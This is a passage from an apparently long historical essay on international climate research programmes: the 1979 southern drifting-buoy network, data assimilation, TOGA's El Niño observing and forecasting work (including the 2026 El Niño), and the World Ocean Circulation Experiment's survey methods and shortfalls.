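The largest gap was over the southern oceans, which were too big to cover with ships. Satellites could estimate air temperature at different heights, but they needed surface measurements as a reference. Planners filled the gap with drifting buoys between 20° and 65° south, according to Coughlan, Smith and Zillman, three Australian meteorologists who wrote about the experiment 25 years later. The buoys measured air pressure and sea temperature. American satellites passing overhead picked up the readings, and a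 French system called Argos located each buoy. The readings reached the World Weather Watch's network quickly enough for forecasters to use them.

Eight countries planned the details: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. They aimed to have 300 buoys working during each of two special observing periods, January–February and May–June 1979. Supply and research ships on their way to and from Antarctica dropped many of the buoys, so the most remote areas had fewer. At best, 70–80% of the target area was within 500 km of a buoy with reliable pressure readings.

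Coughlan and colleagues consider the target of 300 buoys in operation met because the countries released about 368, but each buoy gave reliable data for only 152 days on average. If the countries had released them evenly over the year, only about 150 would have been working properly at any one time. The number was presumably higher in the special periods.

### How data assimilation works

A buoy measures the weather at one point, while a forecast model needs a value for every cell of its grid. Data assimilation is the method that fills in the rest. It starts with a short forecast from the previous analysis, compares this forecast with the new observations, and corrects it. For a single measurement, the correction is:

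analysis = forecast + *w* × (observation − forecast)

The weight *w* depends on how far the forecast and the instrument are likely to be wrong:

*w* = (forecast error)² / [(forecast error)² + (observation error)²]

Suppose the forecast gives a pressure of 980 hectopascals (hPa) at the centre of a storm, with a typical error of 5 hPa, and a buoy measures 960 hPa, with a typical error of 1 hPa. The buoy's measurement gets a weight of 25/26, or about 0.96, and the analysis gives about 961 hPa. Real systems correct many quantities together and spread each correction to the surrounding area. The model then runs forward for a few hours and the process repeats, so information from well-observed regions gradually reaches regions with few instruments.

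A study during FGGE estimated that low-pressure centres far to the south were often 20 hPa or more deeper than forecasters would have thought without the buoys. NCAR's *NMC FGGE Benchmark Analyses*, one of the finished products, covers winds, temperature, humidity and other quantities on a global grid, at 12 pressure levels above the surface, for the first half of 1979. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and a laboratory at Princeton produced similar records, which researchers used for many years.

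### How much the observations improved forecasts

Scientists can test the value of an instrument by running the same assimilation and forecasts with and without its data and comparing the results. Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005) did this in *Global observations and forecast skill*, using 360 seven-day forecasts for each set of observations. One set had no satellite data, and another had only satellite data and surface pressure.

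| Region | Without satellites | With only satellites and surface pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | About 6 hours of skill lost | About 24 hours lost |
| Southern hemisphere outside the tropics | Error at the start as large as in a normal forecast after 3.5 days | About 12 hours lost |
| Tropics | Some skill lost | A similar loss |

These results support the planners' concern about the southern hemisphere, where forecasts were poor without satellites. In the north, forecasts using only data from balloons, aircraft and surface stations were almost as good as those using all the data.

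The observations came mainly from the winter of 1990–91, with checks on data from 2000 and 2001, so the numbers do not measure the effect of FGGE. They also do not show how much the buoys contributed, because the satellite forecasts used surface pressure too. McNally (2014), in *The Impact of Satellite Data on NWP*, adds that a system adjusted for a full set of observations may not make the best use of the remaining ones when some are removed.

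Better models, as well as better observations, improved forecasts. When researchers applied modern models to northern observations from 1950 to 1970, useful forecasts reached about two days further ahead, so the old data could support better forecasts than the models of the time produced.

### What the common plan added

The tests show the value of satellites, but governments might have launched the same satellites without GARP. GARP could plan around a national space programme but could not control it. The American weather satellite that gave GATE's planners a picture every half hour came into service on the first day of the experiment, and nobody had been sure it would be ready. It also sat 15° further west than planned, which reduced coverage of central Africa. Another American satellite missed the experiment.

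Zhang and colleagues describe the funding for GATE as a side effect of the Cold War, because Kennedy had wanted joint projects with the Soviet Union. National agencies also funded research after the experiment. At the University of Wisconsin, for example, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, funded GATE studies, according to SSEC's *GATE*.

The design and timing of GATE are much harder to explain without a common plan. Ships from ten countries formed two hexagons, which required coordination. Up to 15 of them also had to meet at sea to compare their instruments, because otherwise a difference between two ships' readings might have come from a faulty thermometer rather than the weather. The rules for data mattered for the same reason. Separate centres checked the results for each part of the programme, and the United States and the Soviet Union both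 kept archives.

Deploying the buoys probably required a plan too. *Global Drifting Buoy Observations* (2001), a strategy by the international Data Buoy Cooperation Panel (DBCP), describes other early buoy releases as largely uncoordinated, even within a single country. Without FGGE, countries would probably have put their buoys where it suited them and left larger gaps. GARP's committee deserves only part of the credit, because it advised while government representatives did the detailed planning.

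The plan for the buoys set strict standards for pressure and temperature readings but allowed several designs. Many buoys had no drogue, an underwater sail that makes a buoy follow the current, so the wind pushed some faster than others. That made their movements less useful to oceanographers.

Ship schedules from before 1970 would help show what GARP changed. If the Soviet Union had already meant to send a large fleet to the tropical Atlantic in 1974, GARP mainly influenced where the ships went and what they measured. Buoy orders could likewise show whether any of the eight countries had planned a southern network before GARP proposed one. Scientists could also repeat the 1979 forecasts with a modern model, once with all the buoys and once with only those close to the usual shipping routes. The difference in accuracy would give a rough estimate of how much the planned positions improved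 the forecasts.

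## The tropical ocean programme of 1985–1994 and El Niño prediction

In 1982 scientists missed the start of one of the strongest El Niños on record. El Niño is an extensive warming of the upper ocean in the eastern tropical Pacific that lasts at least three seasons and disturbs the weather over much of the world. The failure gave impetus to the Tropical Ocean–Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA), which the WCRP ran from 1985 to 1994. By the end of TOGA, scientists could follow conditions across the tropical Pacific as they changed and forecast El Niño several months ahead with some skill. TOGA is probably the WCRP's best evidence for setting a narrow question and a fixed end date, but the United States supplied about half the money, and El Niño prediction turned out to be unusually tractable.

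### The missed El Niño

The National Research Council's *Learning to Predict Climate Variations Associated with El Nino* (1996), the main American assessment of TOGA, gives several reasons for the failure. Few merchant ships crossed the equatorial Pacific, so regions almost as wide as the equatorial Atlantic went unmeasured. Satellites could estimate sea surface temperature, but aerosols from the 1982 eruption of the volcano El Chichón made the readings unreliable. The event also developed in an unusual order, without the early warming off South America. In the six earlier El Niños that scientists knew best, that warming typically began around April and then spread west.

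Moored instruments on the equator recorded it, but moorings at the time stored their data on tape, so nobody could read the measurements until a ship had collected the tapes.

American agencies had also been careless with long records. In 1972, just as another El Niño was starting, NOAA closed stations on Canton Island and Christmas Island that had run for more than 20 years. Jacob Bjerknes, a meteorologist who had used the Canton data to work out what causes El Niño, wrote a letter of protest, which NOAA ignored. Klaus Wyrtki of the University of Hawaii then set up a new network of tide gauges on Pacific islands.

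Before 1982, planners considered waiting for early signs of an El Niño and then sending out ships. Afterwards, they wanted continuous measurements that reached scientists immediately.

### How an El Niño grows and ends

The trade winds normally blow west along the equator. They push warm surface water towards Indonesia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. Air rises over the warm west and sinks over the cold east, and this circulation strengthens the trade winds. In the 1960s Bjerknes realised that the same process can run in reverse. If the winds weaken, less cold water rises in the east. The east warms, the temperature difference across the ocean shrinks, and the winds weaken further.

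This loop, now called the Bjerknes feedback, links El Niño to the Southern Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between northern Australia and the central Pacific. Scientists call the combination ENSO.

The feedback explains why an El Niño grows but not why it ends. By the end of TOGA, most scientists accepted an explanation called the delayed oscillator, which involves slow waves in the thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper ocean and the cold water below. Weaker trade winds produce a Kelvin wave, which travels east, pushes the thermocline down and helps warm the surface. They also produce Rossby waves, which travel west and raise the thermocline. When the Rossby waves reach the western edge of the Pacific, they reflect as a Kelvin wave that brings cold water closer to the surface in the east.

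A Kelvin wave crosses the Pacific in about 50 days, while the fastest Rossby wave takes about nine months. A Rossby wave that starts in the middle of the ocean therefore takes four or five months to reach the west, and its cooling effect arrives in the east roughly six months after the winds weaken.

Suarez and Schopf reduced this to one equation in 1988:

d*T*/d*t* = *T* − *T*³ − *a* × *T*(*t* − *d*)

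*T* is how much warmer than normal the eastern Pacific is, in scaled units, and d*T*/d*t* is how fast it is warming. The first term on the right is the Bjerknes feedback, which makes the water warm faster the warmer it is. The *T*³ term stops the temperature from rising without limit. The last term is the effect of the returning wave, where *T*(*t* − *d*) is the temperature when the wave started, a time *d* earlier, and *a* is the strength of the wave's effect compared with the feedback.

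Suppose *a* is 0.75 and the delay *d* is 2 units of time. The Pacific has been normal for a while, and a burst of westerly wind has just raised *T* to 0.5.

| Time | *T* now | *T* two units earlier | Rate of change | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.38 | No wave has returned, so the El Niño grows |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | −0.32 | The first returning wave starts to cool the east |
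| 5 | −0.11 | 0.70 | −0.63 | Waves from the warm period are still arriving, so the cooling goes past normal |
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.11 | +0.07 | The cold phase, La Niña, has peaked, and waves from the cold period begin to warm the east |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.79 | +0.66 | A new El Niño begins |

In the equation, a full cycle takes about five times the delay. A six-month delay therefore gives a cycle of about 30 months, compared with an observed interval of roughly 40. This is close enough to make the theory plausible, but the equation produces El Niños at regular intervals, and real ones are irregular. According to the National Research Council, the irregularity could come from random weather, nonlinear effects, or both.

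### The forecast of 1986

A WCRP study group led by the oceanographer Adrian Gill began planning the Tropical Ocean–Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA) in 1982. It aimed to find out how predictable the tropical oceans and the global atmosphere are over months to years, see whether models could make such predictions, and prepare the design of an observing system for routine forecasts.

The planners limited the programme to ten years, starting on 1 January 1985, although El Niño's irregularity was a good scientific reason to leave it open-ended. They thought ten years was perhaps the shortest period that would cover more than one El Niño, and that governments were unlikely to approve anything longer.

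The most famous success came almost at once, from a simple model that Mark Cane and Stephen Zebiak had built to couple the atmosphere to the tropical Pacific. They took the normal conditions for each month from observations and calculated only the departures from them, which kept the model's average climate realistic. More complex models drifted into unrealistic states when modellers joined an ocean to an atmosphere.

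Early in 1986 they predicted an El Niño for later that year. The rapid warming came about three months later than predicted, but their forecast for January 1987, made a year ahead, was essentially correct. A single success is weak evidence. Wyrtki had also forecast an El Niño, and research ships went to Ecuador and Peru in 1975 to observe it, but it did not occur.

The 1986 forecast also provides little evidence about the value of TOGA's instruments, because the model started from winds reported by merchant ships, often with poor coverage, and used no measurements of ocean temperature. Its success suggests that El Niño is a large, slow process that a fairly crude model can capture.

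### The moored buoys

TOGA's planners originally intended to place only a few moorings in the Pacific. They also expected to rely on merchant ships, satellites, and drifting chains of thermometers that ships could drop overboard. But the manufacturer of the American chains could not solve their quality problems, and scientists gave up on the chains in 1986. The US Navy satellite that was supposed to measure winds over the ocean from 1990 never flew. Its instrument went into orbit on a Japanese satellite in August 1996, after TOGA had ended.

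A NOAA laboratory in Seattle had meanwhile developed a cheaper mooring called ATLAS. David Halpern had deployed the laboratory's first buoy in 1976, according to LibreTexts' *Observing El Nino*. Mooring a buoy in 4–5 km of water is difficult near the equator because the surface current flows west while a current about 100 metres down flows east just as fast. An ATLAS buoy measured wind, air temperature, humidity and sea surface temperature, and thermometers on its mooring line measured the water temperature at ten depths down to 500 metres. The buoy sent hourly averages by satellite, and a ship usually had to replace it after six months.

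Stanley Hayes, who proposed the layout of the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array, based the spacing on winds because scientists knew so little about temperatures below the surface. One group had studied 30 years of wind records from Pacific islands and found that winds tended to vary together over about 2–3 degrees of latitude and 15 degrees of longitude, and that it took about 30 observations a month to describe their changes properly. In a separate model study, simulating the sea surface temperature to within about 0.5°C required good wind data along the whole equator and up to about 7 degrees on either side. The array therefore extended from 8°S to 8°N and across almost the whole Pacific.

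At the start of TOGA, three moorings stood along the equator in the eastern Pacific, and a fourth soon followed in the west. In *TOGA-TAO*, Hayes, Mangum and colleagues described the array at mid-programme as the rudiments of a basin-wide system. Tight budgets and limited ship time slowed the work, and the full array of about 70 moorings was ready only at the end of 1994. A suitable ship cost $4–5 million a year, and maintaining the array took one or two ships full time. Vandalism was a continuing problem in the western Pacific because the moorings stood in busy fishing grounds.

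TOGA's planners did not originally foresee the array's success. If the satellite had flown on time, agencies might never have paid for so many moorings, and forecasters would have lacked regular measurements below the surface, which a satellite cannot make directly. TOGA's scientists replaced a failed plan, but the programme ended before they could test the replacement. The array finished the decade on research money, without secure funding for the future, which later caused serious trouble.

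TOGA had more success with drifting buoys than the 1979 global experiment did. Three American laboratories developed competing designs, scientists tested them at sea from 1985 to 1989, and the WCRP's tropical and global ocean programmes adopted a common design in 1991. Half of the new drifters were still working after more than 400 days, and tracking them cost a third as much as before. Fourteen countries contributed to the drifter programme.

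### The campaign in the western Pacific

From November 1992 to February 1993, ships and aircraft gathered in the western Pacific for the Coupled Ocean–Atmosphere Response Experiment (COARE). The water there is warmer than 29°C and storms are frequent, and models poorly represented the exchange of heat between sea and air. Like GATE, COARE placed a dense group of instruments inside a wider network.

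Researchers were lucky to observe a strong burst of westerly wind from 20 December to 3 January. It cooled the western Pacific, pushed warm surface water east, and started a Kelvin wave that deepened the thermocline across the ocean. Heavy rain then left a thin layer of fresher water at the surface, which warmed quickly. These details matter for forecast models because rain changes the surface on which the next burst of wind acts. The measurements also gave modellers a better formula for heat exchange in light winds.

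COARE was one of the most expensive parts of TOGA, and some scientists would have preferred to spend the money studying larger-scale processes more obviously connected to forecasting. Its supporters could reply that agencies had found new funds for it. COARE came too late to influence TOGA's forecasts much, and in 1996 nobody yet knew how much it would improve later ones.

### Who ran TOGA, and who paid

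Three bodies shared the work of running TOGA. A Scientific Steering Group decided what the programme should study and advised the International TOGA Project Office in Geneva, which managed it. The Intergovernmental TOGA Board, with 18 member countries, found the resources. The people who could commit ships and money therefore sat on a separate board from the scientists, but had a regular reason to look at their plans. According to a programme document from the U.S. Government Printing Office, the IOC also supported TOGA, years before it became a sponsor of the WCRP.

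The United States had a parallel arrangement, with its own project office and a National Research Council advisory panel. US agencies spent more than $230 million on TOGA over ten years, roughly half of what the board's members contributed directly. Annual spending ranged from $15 million to $39 million, not counting satellites or ship and aircraft time. By its own account, NOAA provided more than half of the American funding. It therefore paid for at least about a quarter of the whole programme.

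The US government supported the coordinating office in Geneva under an agreement with WMO. The National Science Foundation's share of this support was $66,000 for 14 months (NSF 1991) and $113,000 for 1993 and 1994 (NSF 1993). Other agencies and countries presumably paid more, but the office clearly cost very little compared with the research.

The American agencies did not always work together easily. The National Science Foundation preferred to fund the best proposals it received and would not promise money to a programme in advance. NASA was more interested in space technology, while NOAA wanted better forecasts.

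### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test compares a forecast with persistence, the assumption that the present departure from normal will continue. Scientists usually measure skill by the correlation between predicted and observed temperatures, where 1 is a perfect match. A correlation of 0.6 means the forecast accounts for only about a third of the variation. The scores below come from the National Research Council and cover different periods and regions, so small differences between them mean little.

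| Forecast | Time ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, eastern Pacific | 3 months | About 0.7 |
| Persistence, eastern Pacific | 6 months | 0.5 |
| US government's statistical forecasts, central and eastern Pacific | 6 months | 0.7 |
| Statistical models, eastern Pacific | 9 months | About 0.5 |
| Cane and Zebiak's model, tested on past cases from the 1970s and 1982–83 | Up to 11 months | Above 0.6 |
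| US government's coupled model, with temperatures from below the surface | Two seasons | About 0.8 |
| The same model without those temperatures | Two seasons | About 0.6 |
| Statistical forecasts of North American temperature and rain | 7 months | 0.3 at most |

The comparison between the two versions of the government model is the most useful evidence here of the value of TOGA's instruments, because moorings and merchant ships supplied the only regular temperature readings from below the surface. The last row matters to the public, who care more about rain and cold than about the temperature of the Pacific.

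Forecast skill also depends on the season. Forecasts that start in the northern spring are much worse than average, a problem known as the spring predictability barrier. The trade winds are weak then and the eastern Pacific is at its warmest, so the signs of a coming El Niño are faint and a chance burst of wind can probably change the outcome. Forecasts made in late summer for the following winter are the best, but they leave farmers and governments less time to prepare.

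The early success in predicting El Niño did not last. El Niños were large and fairly regular in the 1980s, but from 1990 to 1994 parts of the Pacific stayed unusually warm, and every type of model failed to predict important changes. TOGA would have looked more successful if it had ended in 1989, even though it had far fewer instruments in the ocean then.

McBean calls TOGA a "highly visible and successful program", and the National Research Council found that it had "largely fulfilled, and in some ways exceeded" its aims. Both had helped to guide it, but the council also acknowledged that TOGA mostly studied El Niño in the Pacific, though it was supposed to cover all the tropical oceans and the global atmosphere. It had not developed observing plans for any other ocean, and its buoys and field campaign came too late to prove their value for forecasts.

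### Forecasting the El Niño of 2026

The very strong El Niño of 2026 has been a harder test of what came after TOGA. Three warm Kelvin waves crossed the Pacific between January and June, according to Análisis' *El Niño* (2026). On 14 May, NOAA gave an 82% chance that El Niño would arrive by July, up about 20 percentage points from April. It also gave a 65% chance of a strong or very strong event from October, according to Live Science's *'The biggest El Niño event since the 1870s'* (2026). NOAA made these forecasts in spring, when forecasts are least reliable, and both outcomes it considered likely occurred. One event cannot show whether 65% was the right probability, but forecasters in 1982 could not give this kind of warning.

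How strong it will become has been harder to predict. NOAA measures El Niño by the sea surface temperature in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific, minus the average departure from normal across the tropics, so that global warming does not inflate the result. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026) compares recent values with those of earlier events, in °C:

| El Niño | June–August average | July–September average | August–October average | Highest three-month average |
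|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| 1997–98 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 2.28 |
| 2015–16 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| 2026 | 1.36 | 1.69 | 1.97 | Not yet known |

On 8 October NOAA gave an 83% chance of a record El Niño in October–December, which it defines as an index of 2.5°C or more. On 12 November it reduced this to about 60% (Financial Express, *How could the ongoing El Nino become the strongest in 76 years?*). To reach 2.5°C the index would have to rise by 0.53°C from its August–October value. It rose by less than that in 1997 and 2015, and by more in 1982. WMO was more confident, and on 9 November it expected the strongest El Niño on record by December (WAM, 2026).

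Models from several North American centres and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts all predicted that the warming would peak in December–February, with sea temperatures 3–3.5°C above normal. These figures include the general warming of the tropics, so they are not directly comparable with NOAA's index. NOAA expected the event to weaken early in 2027. For April–June it gave a 61% chance of normal conditions and a 38% chance that El Niño would continue, according to MundoNow's *El Niño Could Reach Historic Intensity* (2026).

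Forecasters predicted the event months ahead, but the probability they gave for a record fell by 23 percentage points in five weeks, when the three-month forecast period had already begun. For most governments, the early warning is probably more useful than knowing whether the peak will be 2.3 or 2.6°C.

### How much the WCRP contributed

TOGA owed much of its success to its choice of problem, since few problems in climate research offer such a large signal in such a limited area. Shukla (2015) writes in *TOGA* that, before the programme began, research had already suggested that monthly and seasonal averages might be predictable even though daily weather was not, especially because tropical sea temperatures change slowly. The most important changes also take place in the upper tropical ocean, so scientists did not have to measure it down to the bottom.

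American scientists and agencies account for much of the rest of TOGA's success. El Niño research in the United States grew from the work of a fairly small group with ordinary grants. NOAA's own programme in the equatorial Pacific, which had run since 1979, paid for the ATLAS mooring. In 1983 the National Research Council published a plan that dealt only with El Niño in the Pacific. The WCRP's 1985 plan extended this to all the tropical oceans, but there was not enough money for it, and perhaps not enough trained scientists, so TOGA went back to something close to the American plan. This narrower focus helped TOGA succeed, and it resulted partly from the WCRP's failure to pay for the wider plan.

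Permanent weather stations were as hard to influence as they had been during GATE. TOGA named 182 tropical stations as its highest priority for upper-air measurements, but few reported regularly and promptly, and the network was getting worse.

Half of the direct funding came from outside the United States, and several countries in the western Pacific helped to deploy moorings there. Nineteen countries contributed to COARE. In another part of TOGA, 17 modelling groups used the same sea temperatures to simulate the monsoons of 1987 and 1988. The programme also led oceanographers who had kept their data on tape to send it out as they collected it, and by the end anyone could use the array's measurements immediately.

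The WCRP's contribution is hard to measure exactly because the council's assessment counts almost all research on year-to-year climate variations from 1985 to 1994 as part of TOGA, whether or not TOGA caused it. Without the WCRP, American scientists would probably still have made the 1986 forecast and put some moorings in the eastern Pacific. The WCRP seems to have made the most difference in the western Pacific, where they would have found it much harder to complete the array or hold a large field campaign without it.

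## The World Ocean Circulation Experiment

The World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE), the WCRP's other large ocean programme of the time, tried to measure the ocean from the surface to the bottom almost everywhere outside the Arctic, whereas TOGA concentrated on the upper layers of the tropical Pacific. Scientists from 30 countries planned to collect data from 1990 to 1997 but continued into 1998, and they analysed the data until 2002.

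Carl Wunsch, an American oceanographer who helped start WOCE, tells its early history in a chapter of Jochum and Murtugudde's *Physical Oceanography* (2006). He puts the programme's cost at about $1 billion, depending on what one counts. The WOCE International Project Office's *Ocean Circulation and Climate* (1997) gives a figure of $350–500 million up to 1997, excluding the satellites.

### Why climate models needed the survey

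The ocean stores and moves heat and takes up carbon dioxide, so it affects how fast the world warms. In 1979 Wunsch sat on an American committee that estimated the likely warming, and he recalls that it could say little definite about how the ocean would respond. The World Climate Research Programme's *Scientific Plan for the World Ocean Circulation Experiment* (1986) names the inability to describe and model ocean circulation as the main scientific problem limiting climate prediction over decades.

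Until the early 1970s, most oceanographers thought the deep ocean moved in slow, steady currents. In 1973, a British and American experiment in the Atlantic showed that it is full of eddies, which resemble weather systems and are typically about 100 km across. Global ocean models in the early 1980s had cells about 250 km wide, too large to represent these eddies. Computers were improving so quickly that modellers expected to include eddies in global models by the 1990s. Wunsch worried that they would then have sophisticated models but no measurements to test them against.

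Few ships had taken deep measurements across a whole ocean since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Such surveys had gone out of fashion because they seemed to produce atlases but little explanation, and most oceanographers preferred to study one process in one region.

### Could one country have done it?

WOCE's planners wanted about 10,000 stations for a single survey of the world's oceans and another 18,000 for repeat measurements. At each station, a ship stops and lowers its instruments. In the summer of 1992, the Spanish ship *Hespérides* completed 112 stations across the Atlantic in 33 days. At that pace, one ship working without a break would need about eight years for the first survey and more than 14 for the repeats.

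A rich country with several large ships could probably have done the first survey alone, but it would have had to give up most of its other oceanography for years, which no country was likely to do. The planners considered using a single dedicated ship but dropped the idea, and the United States and Britain lengthened three existing research ships instead.

Countries contributed unequally to the work in the Atlantic. The WOCE International Project Office's *WOCE observations 1990-1998* (2003) lists 27 cruises or parts of cruises for the one-time survey of that ocean. Germany supplied nine, the United States seven, France five, Britain three, and Canada, Russia and Spain one each. Most of the 30 countries therefore contributed less or worked elsewhere.

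### The design

A steering group first met in 1983 and published the scientific plan three years later. The plan combined several kinds of measurement because none could describe the circulation alone. Countries made their first commitments at a conference in Paris in late 1988.

| Method | What it measured | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ship sections from coast to coast | Temperature, salinity, oxygen, nutrients and chemical tracers at all depths | Each section shows the ocean at one time |
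| Subsurface floats | Currents, mostly at a depth of about 1 km | Each float covers one depth |
| Surface drifters | Currents and temperature near the surface | Nothing from the deep ocean |
| Moored current meters | Changes in important currents over months or years | A small number of places |
| Satellite altimeters | Height of the sea surface, to about 3 cm | Nothing directly from below the surface |

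The ship sections formed a grid over the oceans. Stations were at most 50 km apart in the open ocean, close enough to detect eddies. At each station, the crews lowered instruments to within 10 metres of the bottom and took at least 24 water samples. Some samples contained traces of CFCs, industrial gases once used in refrigerators, which show how long ago the water was last at the surface.

### How separate cruises became one dataset

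The standards had to be strict because the deep ocean varies so little. Before the 1950s, oceanographers measured salinity chemically, to within 0.02 grams of salt per kilogram of seawater at best. Bruce Warren, in another chapter of Jochum and Murtugudde, points out that this error was about as large as the full range of salinity in the deep Pacific. As in GATE, an apparent difference between two regions could have come from errors in the ships' measurements.

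By the mid-1980s a few laboratories could routinely measure temperature to about 0.001°C and salinity to about 0.002 grams per kilogram. WOCE set its requirements at the highest level attainable and asked many more laboratories to meet them. The WOCE Hydrographic Programme Office published a manual of methods and wanted a global dataset with "uniform standards of accuracy". Scientists on each ship could check its electronic sensors against water samples. Where two sections crossed, scientists could also compare measurements of the deep water, which changes slowly, to look for errors in either cruise's data.

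The WOCE Hydrographic Programme Office had some influence over how scientists ran their cruises. According to the office, chief scientists had to justify any major departure from the requirements in their cruise plans. If a cruise missed the standard, the office classed it as a repeat cruise and did not count it towards the single global survey. A scientist who had told a national agency that the country would complete a WOCE section presumably wanted to avoid that.

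After a cruise, each type of measurement went to its own data centre, in a laboratory that already specialised in it. Independent experts examined the ship data and compared them with data from other cruises. A separate unit tracked what had arrived and what was missing. The WOCE International Project Office reports in its own brochure that "to WOCE standard" became a benchmark for ocean measurements. Wunsch and Heimbach (2006) lend this some support, writing that only since WOCE have data apparently been accurate enough to detect true changes in the circulation, though Wunsch was himself involved in WOCE.

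### From ship sections to heat transport

One of WOCE's main aims was to find out how much heat the ocean carries from the tropics towards the poles. Ships cannot measure this directly, so scientists work backwards from temperature and salinity, using what they call an inverse method:

1. They calculate the density of the water at each depth from its temperature, salinity and pressure.
2. On a rotating Earth, a difference in density between two neighbouring stations shows how the current between them changes with depth. It might show, for example, that the water at 500 metres moves 5 cm per second faster than the water at 3,000 metres. It does not give the actual speed at either depth, so an unknown constant, *b*, remains for each pair of stations.
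3. Sections and coastlines together enclose a region of ocean. About as much water must leave the region as enters it, and much the same applies to salt and to separate layers of water, with an allowance for mixing. Each of these rules gives an equation that the values of *b* must satisfy.
4. There are usually more unknown values than equations. The scientists therefore choose values that satisfy the equations within their likely errors and stay close to a reasonable first guess, which can include measurements from floats.
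5. They multiply the speed of the water by its temperature, its heat capacity and the area it flows through, and add up the results for the whole section.

The third step matters because even a tiny error in *b* produces a large error in the flow. If every value of *b* is wrong by one millimetre per second across a section 6,000 km wide and on average 4 km deep, the error in the flow is 24 million cubic metres per second, more than a hundred times the flow of the Amazon. The rule that water cannot pile up on one side excludes such errors.

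A simplified Atlantic shows how the heat transport follows. Suppose 20 million cubic metres of water flow north each second at 18°C near the surface, and the same amount returns at 3°C in the deep ocean. It takes about 4.1 million joules to warm a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C, so:

heat transport = 20 million × 15 × 4.1 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 1.2 petawatts (PW)

In 2000, Alexandre Ganachaud and Wunsch published the first attempt to combine the WOCE sections in one global calculation. Around 26°N the Atlantic carries about 1.3 PW northward. Ganachaud, Wunsch and others estimate that this is about 70% of the heat that all the oceans carry north at that latitude, which implies a total of nearly 1.9 PW. The Atlantic's 1.3 PW is also about a quarter of the heat that the ocean and atmosphere together carry north there.

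In 2001, the uncertainty in some estimates of ocean heat transport could still reach 0.7 PW, more than half of the Atlantic figure. Researchers later reduced the uncertainty at 26°N to 0.14 PW, or about 10%, using three and a half years of continuous measurements, which a single ship crossing cannot provide.

Comparisons with older surveys showed that parts of the Atlantic at 24°N had warmed by up to 0.5°C between 1957 and 1992 at depths of 1 to 2.5 km, well below the layer where people had expected to look for climate change.

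### The origin of profiling floats

WOCE's most influential instrument began as a way to measure currents. Earlier floats drifted at a fixed depth while underwater listening stations tracked them by sound, so they worked only where there were stations. In 1982 Russ Davis of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the engineer Doug Webb agreed to develop a float that would surface now and then, report its position to a satellite, and sink again.

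They made little progress for three years. Webb first tried to make the float rise with capsules of chemicals that produced gas in seawater. Davis, worried that the US Navy's research office would stop paying, persuaded him to use an electric pump like the one in a much larger French float. The pump moved oil into an external bladder, which made the float expand and rise.

In 1988 the National Science Foundation paid for the first ten floats, which researchers released in the Southern Ocean. Four lasted two years, rising and sinking every 15 days. A float cost about $10,000 and had enough battery power for five years, so a year of data cost $2,000 if the float lasted all five years and $5,000 if it failed after two. Much of the later work therefore went into making floats more reliable. Scientists on WOCE's ship sections released floats along the way, which saved the cost of separate voyages.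 By 1997 they and others had released more than 1,200.

Terry Joyce of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution suggested that the floats would be more useful if they also measured temperature and salinity as they rose. The floats began measuring temperature early in WOCE. Salinity sensors followed in 1995 and barely worked at first, but the improved floats led to Argo, the international array that now monitors the upper 2 km of the ocean.

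WOCE's planners had committed to a global array of floats before a prototype of the final design had entered the water. TOGA took a similar risk on drifting chains of thermometers, without success. WOCE gave Davis and Webb a reason to build hundreds of floats and supplied the ships, but it did not invent the float or pay for its early development.

### What fell short

| Part of the plan | Intention | Result |
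|---|---|---|
| Single global survey | A complete grid of sections | Six sections notably missing, two in each of the three main oceans |
| Repeat sections | One to four visits a year | Many in the western Pacific and North Atlantic, too few in many other regions |
| Fixed stations | Measurements at least monthly | Only a small number kept this up |
| Timing | A "snapshot" of the ocean | Eight years of fieldwork, one ocean after another, plus some sections from the late 1980s |

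The WOCE International Project Office attributes the long schedule partly to "limitations of resources". It gives no reason for the missing sections, but national agencies probably declined to pay for them. Repeat measurements were probably affected most because they mostly show how reliable an existing map is, which attracts funders less than producing a new one.

The lack of repeat measurements limited what the survey could prove. *The mean and time-varying meridional transport of heat at the tropical/subtropical boundary* used repeated measurements from merchant ships crossing the North Pacific. Heat transport there varied by about 0.3 PW between years from 1993 to 1998, with peaks of about 1 PW. A single crossing could easily have fallen in an unusual year, and its data alone could not have shown this. This made it harder for WOCE to meet its second goal, which was to determine how well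 its data represented the ocean's long-term state.

Data also came out slowly, whereas TOGA's moorings sent theirs within hours. The US National Oceanographic Data Center issued the first collected version in the summer of 1998, more than eight years after the first cruise, and the second in 2000. The third followed in 2002 and still lacked data from some samples.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because WOCE had promised to respect the rights of the scientists who collected the data, and because checking takes time. Scientists could get many datasets from the separate centres before the collected versions appeared. Measurements of ocean depth, which every cruise was supposed to collect, reached the archive late because no active centre handled them in the early years.

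### A survey in separable parts

WOCE suited a body that could not give orders because most of its parts were useful by themselves. If France surveyed its sections and another country cancelled one of its own, the French sections were as accurate as before. The inverse calculation then had to use a larger region with fewer boundaries, so it gave less detail, but it still worked. The plan was to require simultaneous measurements only "where absolutely necessary".

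Countries could also take part for their own reasons. The World Climate Research Programme expected some to care more about other benefits than climate prediction. The programme let national committees set their own goals as long as these fitted the common plan. Participants received early access to the combined data, and some got time on major ships.

GATE could not have worked like this, because its managers had to direct the aircraft together each day. WOCE's satellite work could not be divided up either. The American and French space agencies managed the building of the most important satellite, TOPEX/POSEIDON, and WOCE's planners scheduled the experiment around the expected launches. The WCRP's committees could arrange work that could be split up, but they depended on organisations with engineers and budgets for the rest.

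Central leadership may be quicker even for work that can be divided among countries. An American-led effort completed most of the Indian Ocean sections in 1995, whereas the seven countries working in the Atlantic took from 1988 to 1997. The comparison is rough, because the Atlantic had more sections and the plan left part of that ocean until last.

### Would it have happened anyway?

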